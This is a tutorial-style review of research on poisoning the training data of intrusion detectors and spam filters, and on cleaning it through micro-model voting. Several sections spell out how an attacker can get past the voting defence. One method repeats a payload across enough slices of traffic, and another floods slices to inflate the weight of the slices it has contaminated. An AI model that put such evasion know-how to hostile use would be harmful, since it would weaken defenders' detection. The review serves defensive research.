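# Cleaning poisoned training data for intrusion detectors and spam filters

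## Why detectors that learn from live data need it cleaned

An intrusion detector watches network traffic or a computer's behaviour for signs of an attack. A spam filter separates spam from legitimate email, called ham. Traditional intrusion detectors used rules that experts wrote by hand, and these rules often miss new kinds of attack. Researchers therefore turned to programs that learn from examples and keep learning as traffic and mail change. The examples come from the network or inbox being protected, so anyone who can send it a packet or an email can add to them. Sanitization removes suspect items from this training set before the final model learns from it.

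### How the two kinds of program learn

An anomaly detector learns what normal data looks like and flags whatever departs from it. It needs no labels because it treats all its training data as normal. *Anagram* (Wang, Parekh and Stolfo, 2006) describes one such detector. During training, it slides a window of, say, five bytes along each packet and stores every distinct sequence. It then scores each new packet by the fraction of the packet's sequences that are not in the store. A packet with 200 sequences, 50 of them new, scores 0.25, and a score above a set threshold raises an alert.

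The store holds no counts, so a sequence seen once in training is treated as just as normal as one seen a million times. Wang and colleagues left out counts because doing so reduced false alarms. With five-byte sequences and a threshold low enough to catch every attack in their test, the version without counts raised false alarms on 0.006% of packets, against 0.089% for a version that modelled frequencies. But without counts, a single attack in the training traffic is enough to hide later copies of it. If the traffic contains one request that makes a web forum fetch and run an attacker's program, all the request's byte sequences go into the store, and the same request scores 0 when it arrives a month later. Lowering the threshold can't fix this, because a threshold that flags a score of 0 flags every packet.

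A spam filter usually learns from labelled mail. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) describes SpamBayes, a filter with over 700,000 downloads at the time. SpamBayes gives each word a score, s / (s + h), where s is the share of spam messages that contain the word and h is the share of ham (legitimate) messages that do. Scores range from 0 for words found only in ham to 1 for words found only in spam. SpamBayes moves scores based on few messages towards a preset value, then combines the most informative scores into a single score for each message. A message counts as ham if it scores up to 0.15, as spam if it scores above 0.9, and as "unsure" in between.

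A few training messages can also change how a spam filter scores a word. Suppose a filter trains on 1,000 spam and 1,000 ham messages, and the word "tender" occurs in 1 spam and 9 ham. Its spam score, before any smoothing, is 0.1. Adding 20 spam messages that all contain the word, about 1% of the enlarged set, raises the score to 0.70. If the added messages instead contain a more common word, found in 10 of the original spam and 90 of the ham, its score rises only from 0.1 to 0.25. Huang, Joseph and colleagues note in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2011) that attackers therefore face a trade-off, because rare words are the easiest to shift but are less likely to appear in later mail.

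### Two rates

Researchers judge a detector by its detection rate, which is the share of attacks it flags, and its false positive rate, which is the share of legitimate items it flags. If a day's traffic contains 10 attack packets and 10,000 legitimate ones, and a detector flags 8 of the attack packets and 20 of the legitimate ones, its detection rate is 80% and its false positive rate is 0.2%. Even with that low false positive rate, 20 of its 28 alerts are false, because legitimate packets far outnumber attack packets.

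Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues, in *Data Sanitization* (2007), measured false alerts and detected attacks on real traffic. Their test set held about 775,000 packets, 99 of them from attacks on forum software. The Anagram detector, trained on raw traffic that already contained such attacks, raised 544 false alerts (0.07%) and caught none of the 99. After they cleaned the training data, it raised 776 false alerts (0.10%) and caught all 99. Both false positive rates are low, so an operator who sees few alerts cannot tell from their number whether the detector is catching attacks.

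### Accident and design

Contamination is the presence of attacks or errors in training data, however they got there. Much of it is accidental. In *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data*, Mahoney and Chan (2003) searched the traffic of a university server behind a firewall by hand and found 33 suspicious web requests. One was a probe for a backdoor that the Code Red worm installs on Windows machines. The probe failed because the server ran Unix, but an anomaly detector in training would have stored it as normal traffic. The forum attacks that blinded Anagram were also ordinary attacks on a web server, and the attackers may not have known that a detector was there.

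Poisoning differs from accidental contamination, such as worm traffic, because someone deliberately places data in the training set to make the trained model err. A worm outbreak tends to come in a burst and fade as administrators patch their machines, so a cleaning method can look for that pattern. A poisoner can choose the timing, wording and volume of the data, and so may avoid producing such a pattern.

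An attacker needs little access to poison a spam filter. Nelson and colleagues assume only that the attacker can send mail on which the victim will later train, and that the attacker controls the message body but not the headers. An organisation that retrains every week on all the mail it receives would train on the attacker's messages. Careful labelling does not keep the poison out, because the poisoned messages really are spam and so are correctly labelled. The damage comes from the ordinary words inside them. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues observed in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (2006) that a program that learns continuously is even more exposed, because an attacker can shift it gradually, which is hard to notice.

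### What a poisoner wants

The same 2006 paper introduced a vocabulary for attacks on learning programs, which *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) extended. A *causative* attack alters the training data, so poisoning is always causative, while an *exploratory* attack only looks for inputs that the finished model gets wrong. An *integrity* attack makes the detector miss hostile items, and an *availability* attack makes it block legitimate ones, usually until the system is useless. Either can be *targeted* at one or a few items, or *indiscriminate*, meaning that errors across a broad class are enough.

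One aim of poisoning is to let later attacks through, which is called a causative integrity attack. Barreno and colleagues imagine a spammer who plans to send the pitch "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" and first sends the same words rearranged into a harmless sentence. The two messages look identical to a filter that scores single words, so once it has learned the harmless one as ham, the pitch is more likely to pass. This works only if the victim labels the first message as ham. Anomaly detectors need no such label, because they treat all training data as normal. Huang and colleagues describe an attack on one that monitors traffic volume across a network. The attacker plans to flood a particular route and sends extra traffic along it during training. The detector's model shifts to fit large swings on that route, so the later flood no longer stands out.

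The attacker's second aim is to make the detector unusable, in what is called an indiscriminate availability attack. In a dictionary attack, for example, the attacker sends spam full of common words so that a filter trained on it blocks ordinary mail. A user who keeps finding real messages in the spam folder will probably switch the filter off, which also lets the spammer's advertisements through.

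The third aim is to block one chosen item through a targeted availability attack. In a focused attack, the attacker sends spam containing words likely to appear in one expected message. Nelson and colleagues give the example of a contractor who wants to keep a rival's bid from reaching a client and fills spam with the names of the rival's company, products and staff. In intrusion detection, Barreno and colleagues recount an attack by Chung and Mok on Autograph, a program that writes blocking rules against worms. The attacker's machine scans the network so that Autograph classes it as infected, then sends packets that resemble legitimate requests to a chosen service. Autograph derives a rule from these packets and blocks the real requests.

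### The labelling problem

Training data contains too many packets for people to read it and remove the attacks by hand, even when the contamination is accidental. In the test set of 775,000 packets, which covered 100 hours of traffic, roughly one packet in 7,800 belonged to an attack. An analyst who spent ten seconds on each packet would need about 2,150 hours, more than a working year, to check them all.

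In *Casting out Demons* (2008), Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues call manual labelling futile and consider automatic substitutes. Anagram caught 20 of the 99 attack packets when its training data was labelled using signatures of known attacks from the intrusion detector Snort. A heavily instrumented copy of the server, which processes each request and checks for harm, is far more accurate. But one such system adds an overhead of 4,400% to a fully instrumented Apache web server, and it detects only the classes of attack that its instruments cover.

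The lack of labels that makes cleaning necessary also weakens the evidence for any cleaning method, because checking whether the method worked requires labels. Cretu and colleagues acknowledge this problem and report rates only for a class of attacks they had observed in their traffic. An attack that both they and the detector missed would count as normal traffic, so a detection rate of 100% means only that the detector caught all the attacks they knew about.

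In 1998 and 1999 MIT's Lincoln Laboratory built a large, labeled public data set by simulating the traffic of an air force base and inserting attacks at known times. DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded the work. The laboratory used simulation because real traffic exposes private data. McHugh, in *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* (2000), objected that the laboratory had published no evidence that detectors would raise false alarms on this traffic as they do on real traffic. Real networks carry much malformed and odd-looking data, which the simulation seemed to lack. Probes, by far the most common hostile act in practice, made up only 64 of some 300 attacks. The training data, which was meant to teach anomaly detectors what is normal, also contained attacks, although the laboratory listed them.

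Mahoney and Chan then tested the data with a detector that they said "could not possibly work". It read a single byte of each packet that opens a connection and flagged any value that had not appeared in training. When it read the third byte of the sender's address, it found 79 of 177 attacks with 43 false alarms, which was competitive with the best systems in the 1999 evaluation. Once they mixed real traffic into the simulation, it found no attacks. The simulated training traffic contained only 29 distinct client addresses, while their own server had received traffic from 24,924, so an unfamiliar address in the simulation was enough to reveal an attacker.

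In 2008, Cretu and colleagues reported a growing consensus that the field should disregard new results on the DARPA data. They used private traffic instead, which is more realistic, but outsiders cannot check it. Spam researchers were better off because they could use public data. Nelson and colleagues, for example, used a public collection of 92,189 emails already labeled as spam or ham (legitimate email).

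### Cleaning by rule

Without labels for every item, a defender has to clean by rule. The general scheme has four steps:

1. Fit a scoring rule that measures how suspect an item is.
2. Score every item in the training set.
3. Drop the items whose scores pass a threshold.
4. Retrain the detector on the rest.

The first step is difficult because the rule has to come from data, and often the only data available is the set that needs cleaning. For example, a data set might contain ten web requests, with lengths measured in hundreds of bytes. Eight are legitimate, with lengths 9, 9, 10, 10, 10, 10, 11 and 11, and two are attacks of length 30. Each request's score is its distance from the mean in standard deviations (a measure of how widely the lengths spread), and the rule drops any request that scores above 2.

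| Data used to fit the rule | Mean | Standard deviation | Score of an attack | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The eight legitimate items only | 10 | 0.71 | 28.3 | dropped |
| Nine legitimate items (one more of length 10) and one attack | 12 | 6.03 | 2.98 | dropped |
| Eight legitimate items and two attacks | 14 | 8.02 | 1.99 | kept |

A rule fitted to clean data would remove both attacks. Fitted to the dirty set, it catches one attack on its own but misses two together, because the pair raises both the mean and the standard deviation. Making the attacks more extreme would not expose them. If a share p of the items sits at one distant value, their score under this rule cannot exceed √((1 − p)/p), which is 3 for one item in ten and 2 for two in ten. The median would be more reliable than the mean, since it stays at 10 here, but it also fails when attacks make up half the set.

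Three scores recur in research on sanitization. The first is agreement across time, which uses micro-models, anomaly detectors each trained on one short slice of the traffic. The score is the share of micro-models that classify an item as normal. The second is the effect on held-out accuracy, which Reject On Negative Impact (RONI) uses. It is the change in accuracy on labelled data kept out of training when an item is added to the training set. The third is distance from the other data, which outlier filters use. It is how far an item lies from the rest by some measure, as in the example of the ten requests.

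Any of these scores may work against accidental contamination but fail against an adaptive poisoner, an attacker who knows which sanitization the defender uses and designs the poison to pass it. Barreno and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the training algorithm, following the usual security principle that it is safer to overestimate an opponent. They model attack and defense as a game in which the defender commits to a learning procedure and the attacker then chooses the data. An adaptive poisoner would get past the rule in the table by sending two long requests instead of one.

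A poisoner's strength depends on both knowledge and the share of the training data the poisoner controls. Barreno and colleagues cite a theorem that Kearns and Li published in 1993 for a standard mathematical model of learning. If the learner must keep its error rate within ε, an attacker who freely controls a share ε/(1 + ε) of the training examples can in general prevent this. For a permitted error of 1%, that share is just under 1%.

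## Voting by models trained on short slices of traffic

An attack that contaminates two weeks of training traffic often occupies only a few hours of it. A detector trained on the other hours has not seen the attack and will probably flag it. Cretu and colleagues based a sanitization method on this observation in a 2007 workshop paper, then extended it and tested it on more servers in 2008. They train micro-models on short slices of the traffic and drop any packet that too many micro-models label abnormal.

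### The algorithm

The method needs an anomaly detector and two sets of unlabelled traffic. It treats the detector as a black box that can train on a set of packets and then label any packet as normal or abnormal.

1. Cut the first set of traffic into N consecutive slices of equal length, such as three hours.
2. Train one micro-model on each slice. It treats everything in the slice as normal, including any attacks.
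3. Test every packet of the second set against every micro-model. The label L(j,i) is 1 if micro-model i finds packet j abnormal and 0 if it finds the packet normal.
4. Combine the labels for each packet into a score between 0 and 1.
5. Keep the packets that score at most V, the voting threshold, and set the others aside.
6. Train the final detector, called the sanitized model, on the packets kept, and train an abnormal model on the packets set aside.

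The score is a weighted average of the labels:

SCORE(j) = [w₁·L(j,1) + w₂·L(j,2) + … + w_N·L(j,N)] / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_N)

In simple voting, every micro-model has a weight of 1, so the score is the share of micro-models that label the packet abnormal. In weighted voting, a micro-model's weight is the number of packets it trained on, so a busy afternoon counts for more than a quiet night. Suppose three micro-models trained on 8,000, 1,000 and 1,000 packets, and only the first labels a packet abnormal. The packet scores 0.33 in simple voting and 0.8 in weighted voting. Cretu and colleagues found weighted voting slightly better in their tests. But a flood of attack packets increases the weight of the micro-models it contaminates.

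The micro-models could also vote on the traffic they trained on. Cretu and colleagues used a second set of traffic because they assumed an operator might not have room to store the first. Micro-models are far smaller than raw traffic, so an operator can build them as packets arrive and then discard the packets.

The voting threshold V limits how widespread an attack can be before the method misses it. Suppose an attack has contaminated a share Np of the slices. The micro-models trained on those slices label the attack normal, and the others, if they work well, label it abnormal. In simple voting, the attack's score is 1 − Np, and the method removes it only if this score is greater than V. Cretu and colleagues write this condition as 1 − V > Np, where Np is the largest share of micro-models they expect any one attack to poison.

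The method depends on each attack being confined to a short period. Cretu and colleagues argue that this usually holds over long stretches of traffic, because attack packets tend to cluster in time. They concede that it may not hold during a denial-of-service flood or the spread of a worm as fast as Slammer. They suggest that such traffic might be detectable by its unusually high or low entropy, a measure of how varied data is, but they left that check for later work. The method also fails if an attacker repeats one payload in every slice, so they propose sharing abnormal models between sites.

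### What the vote keeps and discards

Splitting 300 hours of traffic into three-hour slices gives 100 micro-models. In simple voting with V = 0.35, the method keeps a packet if at most 35 of the micro-models label it abnormal.

| Packet | Micro-models that label it normal | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack present in 20 slices | 20 | 0.80 | removed |
| Attack present in 64 slices | 64 | 0.36 | removed |
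| Attack present in 65 slices | 65 | 0.35 | kept |
| Legitimate nightly job, present in 13 slices | 13 | 0.87 | removed |
| Legitimate request, present in 90 slices | 90 | 0.10 | kept |

The nightly job is regular, but it runs in only one of the eight slices in each day, so the method removes it as it would an attack. Traffic that appeared only between nine in the morning and six in the evening would be in about 38 of the 100 slices and would also be removed. In practice the requirement is less strict, because a micro-model can accept a packet that was not in its training slice. In these experiments, Anagram's threshold was 0.4, so it labelled a packet abnormal only when about 40% or more of its byte sequences were new. A daytime request that shares most of its text with requests made at night would be labelled normal.

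Some of this loss is deliberate. Cretu and colleagues want to remove attacks and also one-off data, such as the random part of a web cookie. Such strings don't help a detector learn what the site normally receives, and they widen the range of input it accepts. But in the 2007 paper they also acknowledged that the method removes rare legitimate events, which may raise the false positive rate.

### An earlier use of voting

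Researchers had already used voting to clean labeled training data. In *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data* (1999), Brodley and Friedl trained several classifiers and looked for examples whose given labels the classifiers failed to predict. Their majority filter removes an example if more than half of the classifiers get it wrong. Their consensus filter removes it only if all of them do, so it discards less good data but keeps more bad data. In the micro-model method, a majority filter corresponds to V = 0.5 and a consensus filter to a V just below 1.

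Brodley and Friedl cite a 1990 result by Hansen and Salamon on when a majority vote of classifiers is more accurate than each classifier alone. Each classifier must be right more than half the time, and their errors must be independent. For example, three independent classifiers that are each right 80% of the time give a correct majority 89.6% of the time. If all three make the same errors, the majority is right only 80% of the time.

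Cretu and colleagues had no labels to check, so they used micro-models to judge whether each packet looked normal. They trained every micro-model with the same learning algorithm and varied only the hours of traffic it learned from. The models' errors are roughly independent as long as different slices contain different attacks. Some defences for deep networks also train separate models on separate parts of the data and take a vote, but they usually use the vote to make the final prediction.

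### Payl and Anagram

Cretu and colleagues tested the method on two anomaly detectors from Columbia University that read the contents of network packets. One was Anagram, which stores byte sequences. The vote removes whole packets, but for Anagram the researchers also deleted from the sanitized model any byte sequence that appeared in the abnormal model. Anagram therefore treats a sequence that occurs in both kept and removed packets as new. This deletion uses the contents of the model, so the Anagram results do not come from the black-box procedure alone.

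*Towards Self-Adaptive Anomaly Detection Sensors*, the 2010 doctoral thesis of Gabriela Ciocarlie (formerly Cretu), explains that Payl records how often each of the 256 possible byte values occurs, with a separate profile for each service and packet length. Payl then measures how far a new packet's byte frequencies are from the matching profile, allowing for how much each frequency normally varies, and flags the packet if the distance exceeds a threshold. Training on a single attack packet does not make Payl miss that attack, as it does with Anagram, because one packet shifts the averages only slightly. However, an attacker can pad a packet so that its byte frequencies resemble those of normal traffic, and sanitizing the training data cannot prevent this.

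### The test on three servers

The traffic came from three servers in Columbia's computer science department. The server www hosted the department's home page and services such as a staff directory, www1 led to students' home pages, and lists hosted mailing lists. The researchers had 500 hours of traffic, about four million packets with content. They trained micro-models on the first 300 hours, used the next 100 hours to build the sanitized model, and tested it on the last 100. They then swapped the last two blocks and repeated the test.

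The www1 test traffic, already described, had 99 attack packets among about 775,000. The www traffic had 70 among 656,000, and the lists traffic had 81 among 26,000. All the attack packets came from four attacks on the forum program phpBB. The table gives average rates for three-hour slices and the values of V that gave the best detection. FP is the false positive rate and DR is the detection rate, both in percent.

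| Detector and training | www1 FP | www1 DR | www FP | www DR | lists FP | lists DR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anagram, raw traffic | 0.07 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Anagram with Snort signatures | 0.04 | 20.20 | 0.29 | 17.14 | 0.05 | 18.51 |
| Anagram, sanitized | 0.10 | 100 | 0.34 | 100 | 0.10 | 100 |
| Payl, raw traffic | 0.84 | 0 | 6.02 | 40 | 64.14 | 64.19 |
| Payl, sanitized | 6.64 | 76.76 | 10.43 | 61 | 2.40 | 86.54 |

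Sanitization raised Anagram's detection rate from 0% to 100% on all three servers, while the false positive rate stayed below 0.4%. The false positive rate rose most on www, from 0.01% to 0.34%, which is an increase from roughly 70 false alerts to 2,200 over 100 hours.

Payl's detection rate improved on every server, but its false positive rate also rose on two of them, from 0.84% to 6.64% on www1 and from 6.02% to 10.43% on www. On www, false positives grew faster than detections, so the ratio of detection rate to false positive rate fell from 6.64 to 5.84. On www1, a 6.64% rate means about 51,000 false alerts in 100 hours, compared with 76 attack packets caught. The 2007 paper by Cretu and colleagues lists 70,392 false alerts beside the same 6.64%, but that count would be about 9% of the test traffic, so the count and the rate do not agree. Either number of alerts would overwhelm a person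 reading them.

On the lists traffic, sanitization reduced Payl's false positives from 64.14% to 2.40%. The original detector was useless there because it flagged legitimate packets as often as attacks. Cretu and colleagues traced the problem to its profile for packets 161 bytes long. The vote had removed the training packets of that length, so the sanitized version had no such profile. It used the one for the nearest length, 178 bytes, which worked better. Because the gain came from removing one bad profile, it may be weak evidence of how the method would affect Payl elsewhere.

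Cretu and colleagues argue that false positives matter less if no person has to read them. An instrumented copy of the server is too slow to check all traffic, but it could check the flagged packets. They estimate the average response time as

l′ = l·(1 − f) + l·O·f

where l is the normal response time, f is the false positive rate and O is how many times slower the instrumented copy runs. With O = 44, sanitized Anagram on www1 would lengthen the average response by about 4%, while sanitized Payl would nearly quadruple it. Even with automatic checking, then, Payl's false positives would slow legitimate users considerably.

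The researchers also inserted several worms into the traffic, including Code Red and Code Red II, each in a small fraction of the slices. After sanitization, both detectors caught every copy. The worms add some variety to the four forum attacks, but they fit the assumption that attacks are brief because the researchers inserted them that way.

### The claimed fivefold gain

The 2008 paper reports that sanitizing the model gives "a 5-fold increase of the average detection rate". *Online Training and Sanitization of AD Systems*, a short abstract by Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues on the same project, repeats the claim. The figure cannot refer to Anagram alone, because Anagram's detection rate rose from 0% to 100%, and an increase from zero cannot be expressed as a multiple. It also does not fit Payl alone, whose average detection rate over the three servers rose from 34.7% to 74.8%, a factor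 of 2.2.

Two other comparisons give a factor of about five. In the first, sanitized Anagram had 5.4 times the detection rate of Anagram with Snort signatures, which averaged 18.6%. But the claim refers to an unsanitized model, and the version with signatures already had outside help. The second uses the average detection rate of both detectors over all three servers, which rises from 17.4% on raw traffic to 87.4% after sanitization, a factor of 5.0. The researchers do not show their calculation, but the second comparison better fits the phrase "average detection rate".

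On either reading, the figure is a poor guide to what an operator would gain. The average over both detectors combines Anagram's three rises from 0 to 100% with Payl's gains of 77, 21 and 22 percentage points. The factor also depends heavily on how badly the raw detectors did, and Anagram scored zero because its training traffic contained copies of the same attacks. With cleaner training traffic, the factor would have been smaller even if the sanitized detector had performed just as well.

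### Slice length and voting threshold

An operator has to choose the slice length and V. Shorter slices limit an attack to a smaller share of the micro-models. A half-hour attack that falls within one slice contaminates one micro-model in 300 if slices last an hour, but one in 25 if they last twelve hours. If slices are too short, however, each micro-model has too little traffic to learn from and labels ordinary packets abnormal. Lowering V removes more attacks but also more legitimate traffic.

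On www1, three-hour slices worked best with Anagram for values of V from 0.15 to 0.45. Slices of three to twelve hours did equally well at V = 0.45 but not at 0.15. Three-hour slices were also best for Payl, with V between 0.15 and 0.55. On www and lists, the best V for Anagram was 0.01, the lowest tried. This seems inconsistent with the 2008 paper's statement that the best V appears to be the same for all three sites.

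The number of micro-models matters too. In *STAND*, an earlier version of the 2008 paper, Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues (2007) repeated the www1 test at V = 0.45 with only some of the 100 micro-models voting.

| Share of micro-models used | False positive rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.10% | 100% |
| 75% | 0.12% | 100% |
| 50% | 0.13% | 100% |
| 25% | 0.16% | 91.91% |
| 10% | 0.30% | 100% |
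| 1% | 99.32% | 100% |

With a single micro-model, the final detector flagged almost everything, because three hours of traffic cannot represent what the server normally receives. With ten micro-models, the false positive rate fell to 0.30%. The dip in detection at 25% probably reflects which slices were in the vote, since the researchers picked the starting point at random and a small group of slices may happen to include most of the contaminated ones.

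The main weakness of these results is that the researchers chose the values of V that best detected attacks they had already identified. The table therefore shows how well the method can do with good settings, but an operator without labelled attacks could not choose V this way. For Anagram, though, the exact choice seems to matter little. In a separate test with V fixed at 0.35 on all three servers, Cretu and colleagues again detected every attack packet, with false positive rates of 0.13%, 0.26% and 0.10%.

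The small number of attacks is a harder problem. The 250 attack packets in the test sets came from four attacks on one program. If the method works on one packet from an attack, it will probably work on the next, so the packets amount to far fewer than 250 independent trials. The tests are good evidence that voting can undo accidental contamination by short-lived forum attacks at one university department. They are much weaker evidence of how often it would succeed against other kinds of attack, or on a network with different traffic.

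### Setting the parameters automatically

In 2009 the group, including Cretu-Ciocarlie and Stavrou, tried to remove the need for labelled attacks. In *Adaptive Anomaly Detection via Self-Calibration and Dynamic Updating*, they set both slice length and V from the unlabelled traffic. They tested this with Anagram on www1 and lists, but not on www, where sanitized Anagram had raised the most false alerts.

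To set the slice length, they extend each slice until new content has become rare. Every ten minutes they compute

L = r / N

where r is the number of byte sequences that appeared for the first time in the last ten minutes, and N is the number of distinct sequences in the slice so far. If a slice holds 50,000 distinct sequences, 1,000 of them new in the last ten minutes, L is 0.02. L starts high and falls as the traffic begins to repeat itself. The method fits a straight line to the last ten values and ends the slice when the line is almost flat and the values vary little. The resulting slices averaged 2 hours 22 minutes on www1 and 2 hours 20 minutes on lists, somewhat shorter than the three hours chosen by hand.

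To set V, they count the packets that the vote would keep at each possible threshold. If P(V) is that number, they compute

p(V) = [P(V) − P(0)] / [P(1) − P(0)]

Packets that every micro-model accepts stay in the training set at any threshold, so the formula excludes them. The term p(V) is the share of the remaining, disputed packets kept at threshold V. The method chooses the V that maximizes p(V) − V, where a low threshold already keeps most of the disputed packets.

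Suppose 2,000 packets are in dispute. A threshold of 0.10 keeps 1,000 of them, 0.35 keeps 1,700 and 0.60 keeps 1,800. The values of p(V) − V are 0.40, 0.50 and 0.30, so the method picks 0.35. Raising the threshold to 0.60 would admit only another 100 packets, and more than a third of the micro-models labelled each of those abnormal. If p(V) − V has no clear peak, the disputed packets do not fall into two groups. Cretu-Ciocarlie and colleagues regard this as a useful warning that the slices are badly chosen or that the detector is not sensitive enough.

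The method set V to 0.35 for www1 and 0.02 for lists. Ciocarlie's thesis compares the results with those for the hand-chosen settings.

| Settings | www1 FP | www1 DR | lists FP | lists DR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sanitization | 0.07% | 0% | 0.04% | 0% |
| Chosen by hand | 0.10% | 100% | 0.10% | 100% |
| Fully automatic | 0.16% | 92.92% | 0.10% | 100% |

On www1 automatic calibration missed seven of the 99 attack packets. The misses seem to come from the slice lengths, because the automatic V kept detection at 100% when the slices had a fixed length. This is a small loss for a procedure that needs no labelled attacks, and most of the benefit of sanitization remains. However, the researchers used experiments on the same traffic to set the rule for when L counts as flat, and they tested the result on the same four forum attacks. A fairer test would have applied the finished procedure to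 a new network.

Ciocarlie also used a web server's error pages as an easy-to-collect source of partial labels. A request that gets an error page is probably not normal use of the site, so she removed such requests before the vote and put them in the abnormal model. About 6% of the responses from www1 over one day were errors. On 85 hours of its traffic, removing the matching requests cut false alerts from 181 to 120. An attack that succeeds may produce an ordinary response, so the vote is still needed to find those attacks.

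### Keeping the model current

A sanitized model becomes outdated as a site changes. It flags new pages and new kinds of request as abnormal, so false alerts increase. The 2009 paper and the thesis address this by keeping only the 25 most recent micro-models, which cover about 75 hours of traffic. Each new micro-model replaces the oldest, and the updated set votes again to produce a new sanitized model. The micro-models vote on the same slices they were trained on, which avoids storing a second set of traffic.

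Each update for www1 took a little over six minutes on a four-core computer, and a new slice was ready only every two to three hours, so a single server could easily keep up. The computation grows with the number and size of the micro-models, but a busier site could test them in parallel.

Over the original 500 hours, updating brought little benefit. On www1, detection rose from 94.68% to 98.37% while the false positive rate went from 0.61% to 0.62%. On lists, detection was already 100% and the false positive rate doubled, from 0.13% to 0.26%. Ciocarlie concluded that the traffic had not changed fundamentally in that time. Anagram's alert rate reached 30% on some slices, with or without updating, because they held images and other media files whose bytes look random. She recommended sending such files to specialised detectors.

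Updating was more useful over a longer period. When Ciocarlie tested the models on traffic collected from www1 months later, alerts at first increased for both the fixed model and the updated one. The updated model's alert rate then fell back below 1%, while the fixed model's stayed at about 7%. Because this comparison counts all alerts, it shows that the updated model adapted to the site, but not that it still caught attacks.

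The method adapts only to changes that last. A new page that becomes popular for a day looks like a short-lived attack, so the vote removes its traffic until enough micro-models have trained on it. Ciocarlie suggested grouping similar micro-models so that fewer vote and the sanitized model adapts sooner, but she left this for future work.

Faster adaptation also makes poisoning easier. With three-hour slices, simple voting and V = 0.35, an attack must appear in 65 of 100 micro-models to stay in the training data, which takes at least 195 hours of traffic. With 25 micro-models, it must appear in only 17, which takes about 51 hours. Ciocarlie acknowledges that the method cannot distinguish a legitimate change from an attack that slowly contaminates most of the micro-models. The attacker would still have to know or guess how long to continue the attack.

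## Attacks that persist across the slices, and sharing models between sites

Micro-model voting depends on attacks being brief, so an attacker can try to defeat it by sending the same packet throughout the training period. Cretu and colleagues call this a long-lasting training attack and tested their own method against it, using Anagram with weighted voting and V = 0.35. They inserted one packet from mirela, one of the four forum attacks in their traffic, into every three-hour slice and into the second set of traffic.

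| Server | False positive rate, clean | False positive rate, poisoned | Detection rate, clean | Detection rate, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| www1 | 0.13% | 0.10% | 100% | 29.29% |
| www | 0.26% | 0.26% | 100% | 38.27% |
| lists | 0.10% | 0.10% | 100% | 35.80% |

On www1 the poisoned detector caught 29 of the 99 attack packets. Its false positive rate did not rise on any server, so an operator watching the number of alerts would have noticed nothing.

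Poisoning with a packet from one attack also hid packets from other attacks. In a further experiment, each server was poisoned with each of the four attacks in turn, and detection averaged between 45% and 52%. If each inserted packet had hidden only its own attack, the four losses would have added up to 100% and averaged 25%. The actual average loss was about twice that. All four attacks target the same forum program and probably share much of their text.

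### What the attacker has to send

A packet that appears in every slice gets a score of 0 and passes at any threshold, but the attacker needs it to appear in only a share 1 − V of the slices. The table gives the minimum for 100 three-hour slices. The figures for weighted voting assume that half the slices are busy and carry 80% of the packets, and that the attacker uses the busy ones first.

| V | Slices, simple voting | Hours covered | Slices, weighted voting | Hours covered |
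|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 85 | 255 | 63 | 189 |
| 0.35 | 65 | 195 | 41 | 123 |
| 0.45 | 55 | 165 | 35 | 105 |

With Anagram, one packet per slice is enough, so at V = 0.35 with simple voting the attack takes 65 packets, plus one in the second set of traffic. An attacker who doesn't know where the slices begin could send a packet every hour, on a server that receives about 7,750 an hour. The main difficulty for the attacker is how long this takes. Weighted voting reduces the number of slices needed but doesn't shorten the attack, because this example has only four busy slices a day, so reaching 41 of them takes about ten days.

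Weighted voting lets an attacker contaminate fewer slices by flooding them with traffic, because harmless packets add to a micro-model's weight just as attack packets do. Suppose all 100 slices normally hold the same amount of traffic, and the attacker contaminates only 20 of them. To give those 20 slices 65% of the total weight, the attacker must add about 6.4 times the normal traffic to each. On www1 that is roughly 150,000 extra packets per slice, or 14 a second for 60 hours. An operator might well notice such a flood, but under simple voting the extra packets would give the attacker no advantage at all.

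Ciocarlie suggests two defences that a site could use on its own, though she tested neither. The first is for an attacker who knows nothing about the slices and therefore sends the attack as often as possible. The site passes a random sample of its training packets to an instrumented copy of the server. If the copy detects an attack, the site rebuilds its micro-models, leaving out similar packets, which requires it to have stored the original traffic. This defence works poorly against a patient attacker, because a site that checked one packet in 1,000 would have about a 6% chance of finding at least one of 65 attack packets.

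Her other suggestion, active learning, is meant for an attacker with inside knowledge who can send the attack at the same rate as normal traffic. In active learning, a program requests labels only for the items it classifies with the least confidence, and here the instrumented copy would supply them. The site would probably check a packet present in 65 of 100 slices, which is right at the threshold. But the attacker could get past this defence by sending the attack more often, because a packet present in all 100 slices gets a unanimous vote and would probably go unchecked.

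### Payloads that change each time

Many attackers vary their code so that no fixed signature matches it. Cretu and colleagues tested whether such polymorphic attacks could poison the vote. They used CLET, a program that generates differently encoded copies of shellcode (the machine code that an attack runs on its victim), to make 2,100 samples. They put 20 in each of 100 slices of www1 traffic and the remaining 100 in the second set. Every micro-model labelled all 100 abnormal, so the vote removed them, and the final detector performed exactly as it had without them.

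The poisoning failed because the vote accepts only content that repeats. The variation that hides an attack from signatures also prevents training on some copies from making later ones look normal. Each micro-model had trained on 20 samples, but on average 82% of the byte sequences in the 100 later samples were new to it, well above Anagram's threshold of 40%.

Cretu and colleagues conclude that the vote can handle "most common polymorphic attacks", a broad claim to base on one generator. A variant would have passed if more than 60% of its byte sequences had stayed the same from copy to copy, or had come from the site's ordinary requests. Ciocarlie leaves the second kind of attack, which imitates a site's normal traffic, to detector designers. An attacker who wants to poison the vote doesn't need to vary the payload anyway, because a fixed payload worked.

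### Cross-sanitization

An attack that persists at one site may be brief at another. The second site's vote will then remove the attack, and the attack's packets will go into that site's abnormal model. Cretu and colleagues propose that sites exchange these abnormal models and use them to clean their own training data again, which they call cross-sanitization.

Sites share abnormal models because attack packets look much the same wherever they arrive. Normal traffic depends on each site's own pages and programs, so another site's normal model gives little guidance on which training data to keep.

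The simpler way to use a received model is direct differencing, which subtracts its contents from the site's own sanitized model:

M_cross = M_san − (M_abn1 ∪ M_abn2 ∪ …)

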